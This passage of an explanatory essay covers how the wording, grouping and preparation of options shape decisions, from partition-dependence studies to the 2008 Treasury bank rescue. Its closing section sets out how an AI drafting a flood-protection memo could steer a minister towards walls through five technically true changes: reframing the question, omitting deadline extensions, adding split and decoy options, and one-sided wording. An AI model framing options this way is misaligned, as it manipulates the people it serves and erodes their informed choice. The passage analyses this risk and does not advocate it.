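People can overlook their own aims as well. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in an important personal decision. The students then ticked the objectives that applied to them on a master list of about 30, and matched these to the ones they had already written down.

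| Decision | Participants | Objectives ticked | Already on their own list | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a business school | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In each study, the students missed more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. In the second study, the students ranked their ten most important objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of unaided. Of these students, 35% had not originally listed the objective they ranked first.

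A long list of sensible aims might tempt people to tick too many, so the third study asked students to rate the importance of each objective from 1 to 9. Those they had missed averaged 6.8, and those they had thought of themselves averaged 7.4. Mentoring other employees, an objective that no student had mentioned, averaged only 2.9, so the students weren't calling everything important. Bond and colleagues suspect that some students were generous when they matched their own lists to the master list, which would make them seem to have missed fewer objectives than they did. They didn't test whether seeing the master list led anyone to choose a different school or internship.

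They report the same pattern at Seagate, a disc-drive maker that had bought about a dozen software firms and needed common objectives for them. Keeney, who was advising the company, collected objectives from 12 executives one at a time. The executives' job was to know what the company wanted, so this usefully adds to the studies of students, although it is a single case and one of the researchers was involved in it.

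People search for options that serve the aims they have in mind, so forgetting an objective can lead them to miss options that would serve it. If the minister forgets that ambulances use the junction, she won't ask for a design that lets them through quickly, and she won't notice that the memo lacks one. Bond and colleagues cite a 1998 finding by Paul Nutt that firms often judge strategic alternatives by too few criteria and that a wider set leads to better decisions. A firm that considers only cost may see no reason to look further once it has one cheap plan.

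### Waiting and prompting

The internship students had a week to think about their objectives. The researchers told them to return to the question several times, encouraged them to consult other people and sent a reminder halfway through. They still missed as large a share of their objectives as the students who had answered in one sitting. The decisions were different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of waiting, but a week of reflection clearly didn't solve the problem.

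Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, studied why people overlook some of their objectives and how to help them list more. They asked 94 students to list their objectives in choosing a poster, showed them a longer list, and asked why they had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, about 49% said they had thought too narrowly and 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough. Because people can misjudge their own mistakes, the researchers then tested remedies in three experiments.

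The two most effective remedies were giving people the names of categories to fill, and challenging them to do better while warning them that important objectives were missing. Both led people to list more objectives without lowering their quality. Giving examples, or issuing the challenge without the warning, helped less.

Research on memory suggests why a second attempt can work. In 1966, Endel Tulving had two groups learn a list of 36 words. One group reread the list after each attempt to recall it, while the other reread it only after getting stuck three times. Both groups learned the list in about the same time, so people evidently remembered words on later attempts that they had failed to recall at first.

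The fault-tree instructions also contained a warning, which had little effect. But they only asked people to put a number on "all other problems", whereas Bond and colleagues made people write down what was missing. If the minister merely remembers that every memo is incomplete, she may do no better than the students with the shortened tree. She has a better chance if she tries to name three more ways to make the junction safe, but she can only recall options she already knows. The exercise won't help her notice that a roundabout is missing if she has never heard of one.

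### No sentence to check

An engineer reading a memo can correct a false claim about roundabouts, but to notice that the memo leaves roundabouts out, someone has to think of what it could have contained and compare that with what is there.

In theory, a reader can sometimes defend herself just by being suspicious of what she isn't told. Suppose sellers of used vans each know their van's condition, from 1 to 5, and can prove it. If buyers assume that a van without proof is average, a 3, sellers with a 4 or a 5 will show proof. The remaining vans then average 2, so sellers with a 3 show proof as well. The 1s and 2s that are left average 1.5, so sellers with a 2 show proof too. In the end only the 1s are sold without proof, and buyers know that a van without proof is a 1.

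*Missing Product Information Doesn't Bother Consumers as Much as It Should* reports a series of experiments in which people were much too forgiving when sellers deliberately withheld information. Some people don't notice that information is missing, and others notice but draw the wrong conclusion.

The psychologists Frank Kardes and David Sanbonmatsu have studied the first of these problems for decades. In *Descuido de la omisión*, a general article on the subject, they stress that missing information is often important. In a typical experiment, participants judge a product after reading many or only a few of its important features. Those who know less should be less confident and give more moderate ratings, but people who judge a product on its own often give extreme, confident ratings even when important facts are missing. Comparing it with another product can help people notice that a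 feature listed for one is missing from the other's description.

Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, found that people who thought about a product in concrete terms were more sensitive to missing information than people who thought in abstract ones, and made more moderate judgments as a result. This held for both major and minor features. By analogy, a minister who pictures a lorry turning at the junction on a wet night may notice more gaps in her memo than one thinking about "improving road safety", but nobody has shown that the effect extends to missing options.

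A missing option is harder to spot than a missing fact. A van buyer knows that every van has a mileage, so she can see when the seller hasn't given it. If a memo to a minister gives a cost for traffic lights but not for a speed limit, a table of the options will have a blank cell. But if the memo leaves out a roundabout, the table will lack a whole row, and a table with two rows looks as complete as one with three. Suspecting an omission helps the minister only if she knows which options her official should have mentioned.

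### Leaders who ask for more

Some leaders do reject the options they are given. Kennedy kept asking for a narrower air strike on Cuba, and Obama complained that the military had given him one option framed as three. These cases show that an experienced leader can notice that options are missing, but not how often leaders fail to. Leaders who don't notice won't complain, so historians are much less likely to hear about those cases.

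Both presidents were also asking for smaller versions of something already on the list. This kind of gap is the easiest to find, because a decision-maker can see it from the options on either side. If the minister's memo offers traffic lights for £300,000 and an underpass for £2 million, she can ask what £1 million would buy, even if she has no idea of the answer. But if every option in the memo assumes that the junction must stay open to cars, she has no similar clue that closing it is the missing option.

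Johnson's planners had dropped an option of this second kind, withdrawal from Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy mentioned the omission in front of Johnson, so Johnson didn't have to notice it himself, but he still approved the start of a plan built from the options on the list.

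## Does splitting or grouping options change what people choose?

People usually give more money to a policy when it is listed as several items than when it is listed as one, and they judge a possibility more likely when it is split up. Splitting a policy also seems to make people more likely to choose it when they can pick only one option, though probably for a different reason. An official who prefers traffic lights to a roundabout can therefore try to steer the choice without omitting the roundabout from his memo, by listing three kinds of lights separately and putting the roundabout under "other measures".

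Psychologists call this partition dependence, meaning that people's judgments and allocations depend on how someone has divided the possibilities into categories.

### The pull towards equal shares

Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein, in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, give the example of two firms with savings plans. One firm's menu lists domestic stocks, international stocks and bonds. The other lists stocks, domestic bonds and international bonds. An employee who divides her savings equally among the three categories puts two-thirds into stocks at the first firm and one-third at the second, although both menus cover the same investments.

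Most people don't divide things exactly equally. They seem to start from equal shares and then adjust for what they know, but not by enough. A simple averaging model describes this:

judged share = k(1/n) + (1 − k)s

Here s is the share the evidence supports, n is the number of categories, and k is the strength of the pull towards equal shares, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If s is 0.2 and k is 0.4, an item that is one of two categories gets 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. As one of five, it gets 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.20, which matches s because an equal share is also 0.2. As one of ten, it gets 0.16.

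If a memo splits one policy across m of the n categories, the first term becomes k(m/n). Suppose the transport minister has £10 million for road safety, the evidence supports spending 30% of it on traffic lights, and k is again 0.4.

| Headings in the memo | Lights' share if all headings get the same | What the minister gives to lights |
|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of lights, and "other measures" | 75% | £4.8 million |
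| Lights, and "other measures" | 50% | £3.8 million |
| Lights, roundabouts, speed cameras, road humps | 25% | £2.8 million |

The official gets £2 million more for lights by using the first memo instead of the last. That amount assumes a k of 0.4, which is an invented value. With a k of 0.1, he would get only £500,000 more.

### Forecasts and support theory

The same pull affects probabilities. In five studies, Fox and Clemen (2005, *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*) found that people's estimates leaned towards equal probabilities for whatever events the researchers listed, both for separate events and for quantities on a continuous scale. For example, a memo might ask how likely a bridge is to cost under £1 million, £1–2 million, or more than £2 million. Only one of those three ranges is above £2 million. If the ranges are instead under £2 million, £2–3 million, and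 more than £3 million, two of them are, and a cost above £2 million will probably seem more likely.

Fox and Clemen found less bias among people who knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis showed some. Decision analysts often design such questions for other people, so knowing the method evidently doesn't remove the bias.

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, gives another reason why splitting matters. It holds that people judge a possibility by how much support they can find for it compared with the alternative. Unpacking a category into its parts tends to increase its support, because people think of cases they had overlooked or take them more seriously. Suppose a minister finds 30 units of support for "the project will be late" and 70 for "it will be on time", so she puts the chance of delay at 30%. If the memo instead splits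 delay into bad weather, a contractor's failure and a land dispute, she might find 15, 15 and 10 units, a total of 40. Her estimate of the chance of delay then rises to 40 out of 110, or 36%.

In support theory, the effect of splitting a category depends on what comes to mind, while in the averaging model it depends on the number of categories. Moving the boundaries between cost ranges doesn't remind anyone of a new danger, so the averaging model's pull towards equality explains that case better. Fox and Clemen also argue that earlier explanations of the fault-tree results, such as availability, can't fully account for partition dependence.

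But equal shares can't fully explain the fault-tree results either. The full tree sorted the reasons why a car won't start into seven categories. Researchers later removed three, leaving four, including "other". If people had ignored the evidence and divided the failures equally, the combined share for "other" and the removed categories would have dropped from four-sevenths (57%) to one-quarter (25%), or by 32 points. The students' figures dropped by 33 and 38 points with the two shortened trees. Even the strongest possible pull toward equal shares in the averaging model couldn't produce drops that large, so the students had probably also overlooked some of the missing causes. The mechanics' drop of 23 points would require a k of about 0.7.

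### Dividing a budget

Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found partition dependence when people divided money among beneficiaries, spread experiences over time and chose several items from a menu. In one experiment, category headings influenced which snacks business students picked. Some students saw the headings "cookies", "crackers" and "fruits and vegetables", while others saw "cookies and crackers", "fruits" and "vegetables".

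In another experiment, people divided charitable donations in two steps, first between local and international funds and then among the local ones. Suppose there are four local funds and one international fund. The first step pulls the international fund's share towards a half, whereas a single list of five would pull it towards a fifth. Similarly, an official could get more money for buses by asking the minister to divide her budget between roads and buses before she sees the separate road schemes.

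*Diversification bias and partition dependence* (Li, 2022) repeated three of these experiments online with 607 Americans. Partition dependence appeared in all three, but in two the effect was clearly smaller than in the original experiments. When people divided financial aid among students from different income brackets, the gap between the two groups of participants was 2.1 standard deviations, compared with 3.5 in the original. For the charities, it was 0.4, compared with 1.3.

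The new experiments may have weakened the effect by changing the setting. The original participants were Duke University students dividing aid at their own university. Leonardo Cohen, who reviewed the plan for the replication, pointed out that some online participants might never have heard of Duke (Peer Community In's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022)). He also suspected that the original statistical method had exaggerated the effect, and that many people would misunderstand the two-step charity question. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. Most of these choices, including the financial aid, charity and wine decisions, were also hypothetical (Williams et al., 2020).

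One of the original experiments has failed to replicate. In it, people took several sweets from three bowls containing four kinds, and seemed to spread their choices across the bowls as well as the kinds. Zax, Bass and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 300 participants and found no clear evidence that the bowls mattered. They don't dispute partition dependence in general, and Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2019) found it in a different task, in which children shared out food tokens among zoo animals. Perhaps the results differed because people already know which sweets they like but are unsure how much food each animal should get.

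Companies face a problem like the minister's when they divide capital among their divisions. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, found in firms' records that investment tended towards equal amounts for each business unit. Lobbying by the heads of weak divisions could explain this, so the researchers also asked experienced managers to divide the capital of an imaginary firm, where nobody could lobby them. The managers' allocations still varied with how the firm was organised into divisions and subdivisions.

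If this carries over to government, an official can shift money between regions by changing an organisation chart. Suppose a ministry has three regional offices and the official splits one of them in two. If the budget is divided equally among offices, that region's share rises from a third to a half, although its roads and population are the same.

An equal division is a sensible start if a minister knows nothing about four programmes, and a weak programme may need money to improve. But Bardolet and Lovallo (2010), in *The hand of corporate management in capital allocations*, found that among businesses that needed cash, firms with several businesses invested more heavily in the less profitable ones. They found no evidence that this made those businesses more likely to become profitable.

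### Choosing one option

A minister who must choose one design for a junction can't split her choice among several, so the tendency to divide things equally among the options can't explain what she chooses. How the options are grouped may still affect her choice.

Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein ran seven studies on whether grouping options changes what people choose. One menu listed three animal charities on separate lines and named three environmental charities together on a fourth. Of the people who saw it, 85% chose an animal charity, compared with 53% when the grouping was reversed. Participants wrote down the name of their choice, so picking a charity from the shared line took no extra effort.

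| What people chose | When listed separately | When grouped together |
|---|---|---|
| A charity, film, book or magazine of a given type | 78% | 42% |
| One of three riskier gambles | 22% | 7% |
| To give a stranger at least $2 out of $10 | 73% | 54% |
| One of three indoor chores | 82% | 44% |

Across the seven studies, listing an item separately raised its chance of being chosen by an average of 28 percentage points. In the studies in the first three rows, some participants received what they chose or had their decision carried out with real money, so the effect isn't limited to hypothetical choices.

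One possible reason is that people pay more attention to items on separate lines. If so, listing unpleasant options separately should make them less popular, because people would dwell on what they dislike. The chores were a test of this, but people still favoured the ones listed separately.

Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein think people take a separate line as a sign that an item is popular. In one study, people's estimates of how many others would choose an item were 23 points higher when it was listed separately. In another, the grouping shifted choices by 41 points among people who saw the menu first, and by 29 points among those who estimated each type's popularity before seeing it. Beliefs about popularity therefore seem to explain some of the effect, but most of it remained.

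*Comparison, Grouping, and Preference*, a 1999 paper by Brenner, Rottenstreich and Sood, suggests another cause. They argue that people compare items within a group more than items in different groups, and that comparison makes each item less attractive when all of them have significant drawbacks. If the memo discusses the roundabout, the speed limit and the underpass in one paragraph, the minister may notice that the roundabout needs more land than the speed limit and is still expensive, though cheaper than the underpass. The minister is less likely to compare the lights with these options, because they are listed on their own lines. Comparison can't be the whole explanation, because grouping also affected how much people gave a stranger, where there were no competing products to compare.

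The minister may not care which option is most popular, but she may take an option's being listed on its own line as a hint about what her official thinks, just as she might take his choice of wording. If she suspects he is trying to steer her, the same layout may make her less likely to choose that option.

Splitting a favourite can also backfire when a group votes. Suppose five councillors want lights and four want a roundabout, each has one vote, and the option with the most votes wins. If the memo lists three kinds of lights and their supporters split two, two and one, the roundabout wins with four votes. The official would do better to list the lights once and settle the type later.

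### Doctors and treatment menus

Tannenbaum, Doctor and colleagues (2014), in *Nudging Physician Prescription Decisions by Partitioning the Order Set*, tested whether grouping options affects the choices professionals make in their own field. They sent a questionnaire to 166 primary care providers around Chicago, and 84 replied. Each read seven descriptions of patients with acute respiratory infections and chose treatments from a menu.

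For patients who did not need antibiotics, one version of the menu listed over-the-counter medicines separately and grouped the prescription drugs, while the other did the reverse. For patients who did need antibiotics, the menu listed separately either the narrow-spectrum drugs, which act on fewer kinds of bacteria, or the broad-spectrum ones. Providers chose the more aggressive treatments 11.5 percentage points less often when the menu grouped them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 20.1 points).

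That is less than half the average effect in the seven studies of ordinary people. Medical training may have reduced the effect, but the choices also differed, since a patient's symptoms can make one treatment clearly better, while choosing between charities is a matter of preference. The patients were imaginary, and a doctor with a real patient might think harder or be in more of a hurry. Still, this is the closest evidence here to an official preparing a menu for an expert decision-maker, and the menu did affect what the doctors chose.

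### What weakens the effect

People who know the subject are probably less affected by how options are grouped, but the evidence is mixed. Fox and Clemen's result for probabilities supports this, and Fox and colleagues found that grouping had less influence on wine choices among people with more wine expertise. Li repeated the wine experiment and found no such difference. Both wine results depend on how well the researchers measured expertise, and Cohen objected that the original study measured it by how many bottles people drank.

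Grouping also seems to affect people less when they have firm views. In the experiment about giving money to a stranger, 48% of participants gave exactly nothing or exactly half, which suggests that many had a rule in mind before they saw the menu. Among the others, grouping shifted the share who gave at least $2 by 44 points, compared with 19 points among all participants. But this comparison may exaggerate how much firm views matter, because the menu could have influenced who gave nothing or half.

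A minister can also roughly divide the budget herself before she opens the memo, so that its headings aren't her starting point. The participants who estimated popularity first did something similar, which reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

Using two groupings allows a more exact correction. In the road safety example, the minister gives lights 48% of the budget when they occupy three of four headings and 28% when they occupy one of four. Under the averaging model, the 20-point gap equals k × (0.75 − 0.25), so k is 0.4. The pull in the first answer is therefore 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. Subtracting it from 0.48 leaves 0.18, and dividing by 1 − k, or 0.6, gives 0.30, the share the evidence supports. This works only if the pull is equally strong both times and she doesn't just repeat her first answer.

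Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, start from a similar model, which combines the support for an event with a prior belief that all the listed events are equally likely. They derive a method for reducing partition dependence in probability judgments and report preliminary evidence that it works. A minister setting a budget could ask two officials to group the same programmes independently, then review any programme whose share differs a lot between the two lists.

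## Why do ready-made solutions win in a crisis?

Decision-makers have little time in a crisis, and they can act sooner on a plan that is already drafted than on a better one that is not. An advisor who prepares early may therefore get a plan adopted without persuading anyone that it is the best. But many prepared plans fail. In 2008 the US Treasury spent months preparing for a bank collapse but did not carry out the plan its own secretary preferred.

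### Answers looking for questions

Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, argued that people often don't make decisions the way textbooks describe, by noticing a problem, listing ways to solve it and picking one. They focused on "organized anarchies", organisations with inconsistent goals, whose members don't understand how the organisation gets its results and drift in and out of decisions. Their main example was the university.

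In the garbage can model, problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities flow through an organisation as four almost independent streams. A choice opportunity is an occasion when people expect a decision, such as a budget meeting. Participants throw problems and solutions into it as if into a garbage can, and which solution gets attached to which problem depends largely on what is there at the time. A solution is "an answer actively looking for a question", like a computer whose owner then discovers that it can run the payroll.

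Cohen and colleagues also simulated 324 situations on a computer, each with ten people, ten choices and twenty problems. On average, the simulated organisations made nine of the ten choices but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. They often made a choice before any problem was attached to it, or after its problems had moved to another choice. Such choices made up 45% of all choices when the workload was light and 64% when it was heavy.

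The simulation shows how an organisation can make many decisions but solve few problems. It doesn't test whether ready-made solutions win, because it contains no individual solutions, only a number for how efficiently people's effort solves problems. The claim that people start with a solution and then look for a problem it fits rests on the verbal theory and the studies of universities behind it.

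### Three streams and a window

The political scientist John Kingdon adapted the model to the US federal government in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). His three streams are problems people want the government to deal with, policies specialists are working on, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A policy window is a short opportunity to join all three. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say the framework explains policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

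Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention can shift quickly, but solutions develop slowly in what Kingdon called the "policy primeval soup", where specialists criticise and revise one another's ideas. If a problem becomes urgent overnight but a workable proposal takes years to develop, any proposal available that week must predate the crisis. Even so, most windows of opportunity close before anyone can use them.

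A policy entrepreneur is a person who promotes a prepared solution and waits for a problem or political opening to attach it to. He first discusses the idea with specialists and officials until it sounds familiar, which is called softening up. He also keeps a draft ready, with current costs and the legal powers it would need. When an opening comes, he presents the draft as the answer to whatever problem has everyone's attention, a step called coupling. For example, an official who wants traffic lights at a junction can offer the same drawings as a safety measure after a fatal crash, or as a way to cut fumes by smoothing traffic after a report on exhaust.

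Coupling can even happen by accident. In March 2008, two weeks after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, the Treasury published a plan to reorganise financial regulation. Its staff had asked for public comments on the subject the previous October and had been discussing it even before then. Swagel (2009), then the department's assistant secretary for economic policy, writes in *The Financial Crisis* that reporters nevertheless called the plan the Treasury's "response" to the crisis.

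### What a crisis changes

Suppose a lorry hits a school bus at the junction. The official has drawings ready for the lights, while the roundabout needs six more weeks of design. The minister values the lights at 6 and the roundabout at 10, and she loses c for each week of delay. Waiting for the roundabout gains her 4 but loses her 6c, so she waits only if c is below about 0.67. In a quiet year, c might be 0.1, and she would wait. After the crash, when every week brings angry parents and perhaps another accident, c might be 1, so she takes the lights.

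The official has hidden nothing, and her ranking hasn't changed. He gained his advantage a year earlier, when he chose which design to finish. She can reduce that advantage by lowering the speed limit for six weeks, which makes waiting less harmful.

People in a hurry also consult fewer colleagues, so there are fewer chances for someone to catch a mistake or suggest an alternative. In September 2008 the Treasury promised up to $100 billion each to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. Like many decisions of the time, this limit "did not receive considered discussion across the building", according to Swagel, and the next administration raised it.

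A crisis also makes the default, the outcome if nothing is approved, worse. The deadline leaves fewer options, and the bad default makes people more willing to accept one of them, as in Oregon's school referendums.

### The plan behind the glass

After Bear Stearns collapsed, Treasury officials wanted a plan in case things got worse. Phillip Swagel and his colleague Neel Kashkari wrote a memo on how to rescue a banking system short of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. They went through more than a dozen drafts in March and April 2008 as they discussed it within the Treasury and with the Federal Reserve. In April, they and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson took the memo, titled "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan," to Fed chairman Ben Bernanke (Bank Director's *Break the Glass*).

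The memo envisaged a fund of $500 billion and listed four options. By early 2009 they had met very different fates.

| Option in the memo | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Buy banks' bad mortgage assets | Paulson proposed it to Congress in September and dropped it in October; a version returned in 2009 |
| Insure those assets | The government did this for some assets of Citigroup and Bank of America |
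| Buy shares in banks | The Treasury put $194 billion into 317 institutions by late January |
| Refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee | The Treasury did not do this on a large scale |

Nobody at the Treasury thought Congress would approve any of this in the spring. The economy was still growing, and asking for such a fund would have required Paulson and Bernanke to announce that the financial system was close to collapse. Swagel feared it might be too late by then.

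They made that announcement to congressional leaders on 18 September, three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The night before, Treasury and Fed staff had held a series of calls to find options. Swagel recalls three for stabilising the whole system, all "familiar" from the spring: buying shares, buying assets and refinancing mortgages. On 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. The proposal would have barred courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions.

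Paulson preferred buying assets because he disliked government ownership of banks and thought that announcing a large buyer would by itself raise prices. Swagel adds that a request to buy bank shares would have won no votes from House Republicans, and that Democrats would not have passed it alone. Swagel may be right, but nobody made that request to Congress, and he concedes that readers will find his account defensive.

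The House rejected the first bill by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September, and the S&P 500 share index fell almost 9% that day. The House passed an amended version by 263 to 171 on 3 October. The fall in share prices had shown members what might happen if they passed no bill, though the amendments may also have changed some votes.

### Why the Treasury bought bank shares

Ten days later the Treasury offered to buy shares in the country's largest banks. Three people who worked on the switch, Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), describe it in *Bank Capital, Phase 1*. One reason was speed. Banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage securities, and the Treasury learned that it probably could not run even small test auctions before December.

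Buying shares also added more capital per dollar than buying mortgage securities. Suppose a bank values some of these securities at $80 million. If the Treasury buys them for $80 million, the bank gains cash but no capital. If the Treasury pays $90 million, the bank's capital rises by $10 million. If the Treasury spends the same $90 million on new shares in the bank, capital rises by the full $90 million. Jester and colleagues estimated that each dollar of capital could support $8 to $12 of lending.

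Officials had been working for some time on a scheme to match the money banks raised from private investors, but by October hardly any bank could raise money. From 9 to 13 October they wrote terms for a purchase by the Treasury alone and set aside $250 billion for it. They could not legally force banks to accept, so they made the terms generous. The heads of the nine largest banks agreed on 13 October.

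The law allowed this because it defined "troubled assets" in two ways. The first definition covered mortgages and related securities. The second covered any other financial instrument that the secretary, after consulting the Fed's chairman, judged it necessary to buy for financial stability. Jester and colleagues had doubted the asset plan and thought it important for any law to give the Treasury broad authority.

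Swagel insists that the asset plan was sincere and not a "bait-and-switch". But Jester and colleagues write that Paulson told President George W. Bush before the final vote that buying into banks would probably be necessary. Both accounts can be true if Paulson changed his mind in late September. Either way, the public debate was mostly about toxic assets, while the bill allowed a step that Treasury officials believed Congress would have refused if asked directly.

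The memo probably saved time, because officials had already discussed the main options with the Fed. But the idea of buying shares was also available from outside. Brookings' *Making the Rescue Package Work* (2008), finished on 9 October, urged the Treasury to recapitalise banks as well as buy their assets. When the government bought banks' shares, it also guaranteed their new debt, which was not among the memo's four options. Swagel says officials were hearing that idea from Wall Street economists. A simple new idea can evidently become policy in about a week, even in a panic.

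The memo also fits Kingdon's model better than the garbage can model. Swagel and Kashkari wrote it for a problem they could see coming, so their solution was tied to a problem from the start, but Congress was not yet willing to act.

### Ready, but too slow

The asset purchases are a counterexample. Treasury staff kept designing them with help from academic auction experts after the Treasury switched to buying shares. On Sunday 26 October the team reported that it could make the purchases work, but Paulson and his senior staff cancelled them that evening.

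The first auction would have spent perhaps a few hundred million dollars in December, and later ones $5 billion to $10 billion a month. Swagel and his colleagues thought the programme needed at least $200 billion to make a difference, which would have taken 20 to 40 months. They also wanted to keep money for the next failing company. The auctions were ready to start but would have taken too long to have an effect, and in a crisis how soon a policy takes effect matters more than how soon it can start.

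Another plan was workable but had no political support. In October 2007, Treasury staff devised an interest subsidy to help people keep their homes. Congress was reluctant to reward "irresponsible" borrowers, so the plan went unused until the Obama administration adopted a refined version in March 2009.

Meanwhile the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had proposed to cover half of lenders' losses on modified mortgages that later failed. According to Swagel, Elizabeth Warren, who chaired the panel overseeing the $700 billion fund, conceded to Treasury staff that this would benefit banks more than homeowners. He inferred that she backed it in public because it seemed to be the only plan anyone had offered. This is an opponent's reading of her motives, but people who feel that something must be done do tend to support whatever has been proposed.

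### Does the theory predict anything?

Critics complain that the theory explains events only after they happen. Once a government has adopted a policy, a historian can nearly always find a problem, an earlier draft and some political change, and say that a window opened. If nothing happened, the historian can say the streams failed to meet. To make a prediction, a researcher would have to say in advance what counts as an open window and which proposals are ready for it.

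Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, reviewed the articles that Kingdon's work had inspired. They found that the approach was intuitive and easy to take up, but that most applications engaged only superficially with wider policy theory. Van den Dool and Qiu (2025), in *Policy processes in China*, found 178 articles that applied it to China, 156 of them in Chinese, and report that the number is growing. So many applications show that researchers can use the approach to describe events under very different governments. They are weaker evidence that the theory is true, since a framework that could fit any events would also attract many users.

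Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026) see a similar weakness in research on policy change after crises, where explanations tend to be specific to one case, which makes general patterns hard to find. They add that crises do not always produce change, and that any change may be marginal. Howlett, McConnell and Perl object that three-stream models help explain only some parts of policymaking. The asset auctions support this objection, because the Treasury dropped the policy during implementation, after all three streams had met and Congress had passed a law.

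Defenders have replied by turning Kingdon's metaphors into hypotheses that evidence could contradict, as set out by DeLeo and colleagues. Some researchers now test these hypotheses outside national case studies. DeLeo and Chow, for example, did so in US state legislatures in a 2025 article included in a Policy & Politics collection (2026). Others are revising the theory, including Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026), who extend it from ambiguity to uncertainty in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*. The distinction matters to an advisor because better data can resolve uncertainty about how many banks are insolvent, but not ambiguity about whether the crisis is about banks or homeowners.

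These replies are reasonable, but they mostly amount to a promise of a testable theory. For now, the framework is more useful to a researcher deciding where to look than to an advisor trying to predict whether his plan will win.

### Plans that never found a window

Most case studies start from an adopted policy and trace it back to an old draft. Forgotten drafts leave few records, so this method can make preparation look more effective than it is.

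Adopted policies alone can't show whether having a draft ready improves an idea's chances. Two governments might each adopt 20 policies, ten drafted in advance and ten not. If officials in the first had 100 drafted ideas and 900 undrafted ones, a drafted idea had a 10% chance of adoption and an undrafted one about 1%. If officials in the second had 500 of each, both kinds had a 2% chance. A historian who studied only the adopted policies would find ten of each kind in both governments.

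This is also a problem for practical advice. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) offers policymakers four strategies to improve an idea's chances of adoption. Testing whether such strategies work would require counting how often people followed them and failed.

Researchers can study failures if they look for them. IPPA's *Multiple Streams Framework*, a description of a 2025 conference panel, cites van den Dool's work on a proposed Chinese ban on live poultry sales that proved infeasible. Old contingency memos are even more useful, because they list the options before anyone knows which will succeed. The Treasury's memo listed four options, only one of which became a large programme that autumn. A fair test would need many such memos, including those written for crises that never happened.

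### What a draft can do that an argument can't

An advisor who argues for traffic lights over a roundabout has to convince the minister that the lights are better, and an engineer can respond the same afternoon. If the advisor brings finished drawings instead, the engineer needs six weeks to produce a rival set. The minister may agree with the engineer and still approve the lights because no other design is ready.

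A draft also contains details that nobody has argued for. People in a hurry still check some of them. Congress noticed the clause that barred court review, and the final law provided several layers of oversight. But the effects of a broad definition are hard to foresee, and an official who understands the wording better than the people voting on it can gain options they never discussed.

Unlike argument, preparation is of little use until a policy window opens, and Swagel and Kashkari could not open one in April 2008. It also favours whichever plan can take effect soonest, which may not be the one its author prefers.

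Swagel and Kashkari listed four options, and there is no sign that they meant to steer Paulson towards any of them. But an official with a favourite could write an equally complete list and do the legal and technical work for only that one. Someone checking his memo for missing options would find none, but in a crisis the minister could use only the option he had prepared.

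## How could an AI drafting option memos steer a decision without arguing for it?

An AI could steer a decision the way a human official can, by choosing the question, the options and the wording. It would not have to say anything false or recommend an option. Unlike an official, one AI could do this for dozens of offices at once, possibly without anyone intending it.

### A fair memo

A minister has £60 million to spend on flood protection in a valley where 10,000 homes are at risk, and she asks an AI for options. A fair memo opens with her own question, "How should we spend £60 million to reduce the harm from floods in this valley?" It then lists four programmes that would each use the whole budget.

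| Programme | Homes protected | Years to finish | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream storage (paying farmers to let fields flood) | 6,000 | 7 | Farmers lose crops in wet winters |
| Walls in four towns | 5,000 | 4 | No help for the villages |
| Flood doors and pumps for individual homes | 4,500 | 2 | Streets still flood |
| Buying the most exposed homes | 300 | 3 | Families have to move |

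The AI adds that the funding period is five years, that the finance ministry has twice extended it for slower schemes, and that the minister can carry the money over to next year if she wants more time.

### Five changes, all of them true

Now suppose the AI favours the walls, which here means only that its memo makes her more likely to choose them. It makes five changes:

1. It restates the question as "Which flood defences should we pay for?" Buying homes is not a defence, so that programme disappears.
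2. It drops storage and writes, "Schemes that take more than five years are not feasible within the funding period." It leaves out the two extensions.
3. It splits the walls into two variants, medium walls in four towns and low walls in six. People tend to favour a programme that fills more of the list, but the minister might now pick the low walls.
4. It adds high walls in two towns. The four-town walls are now in the middle, where options tend to gain support.
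5. It writes that the doors and pumps would "leave 5,500 homes unprotected" and that the four-town walls would "protect 5,000 homes". The walls would also leave 5,000 homes unprotected.

The table shows how her likely choice might move, using invented percentages.

| Memo | Storage | Four-town walls | Other walls | Doors and pumps | Buying homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair version | 50% | 20% | – | 20% | 10% |
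| After change 1 | 56% | 22% | – | 22% | – |
| After change 2 | – | 50% | – | 50% | – |
| After change 3 | – | 40% | 20% | 40% | – |
| After change 4 | – | 50% | 15% | 35% | – |
| After change 5 | – | 60% | 15% | 25% | – |

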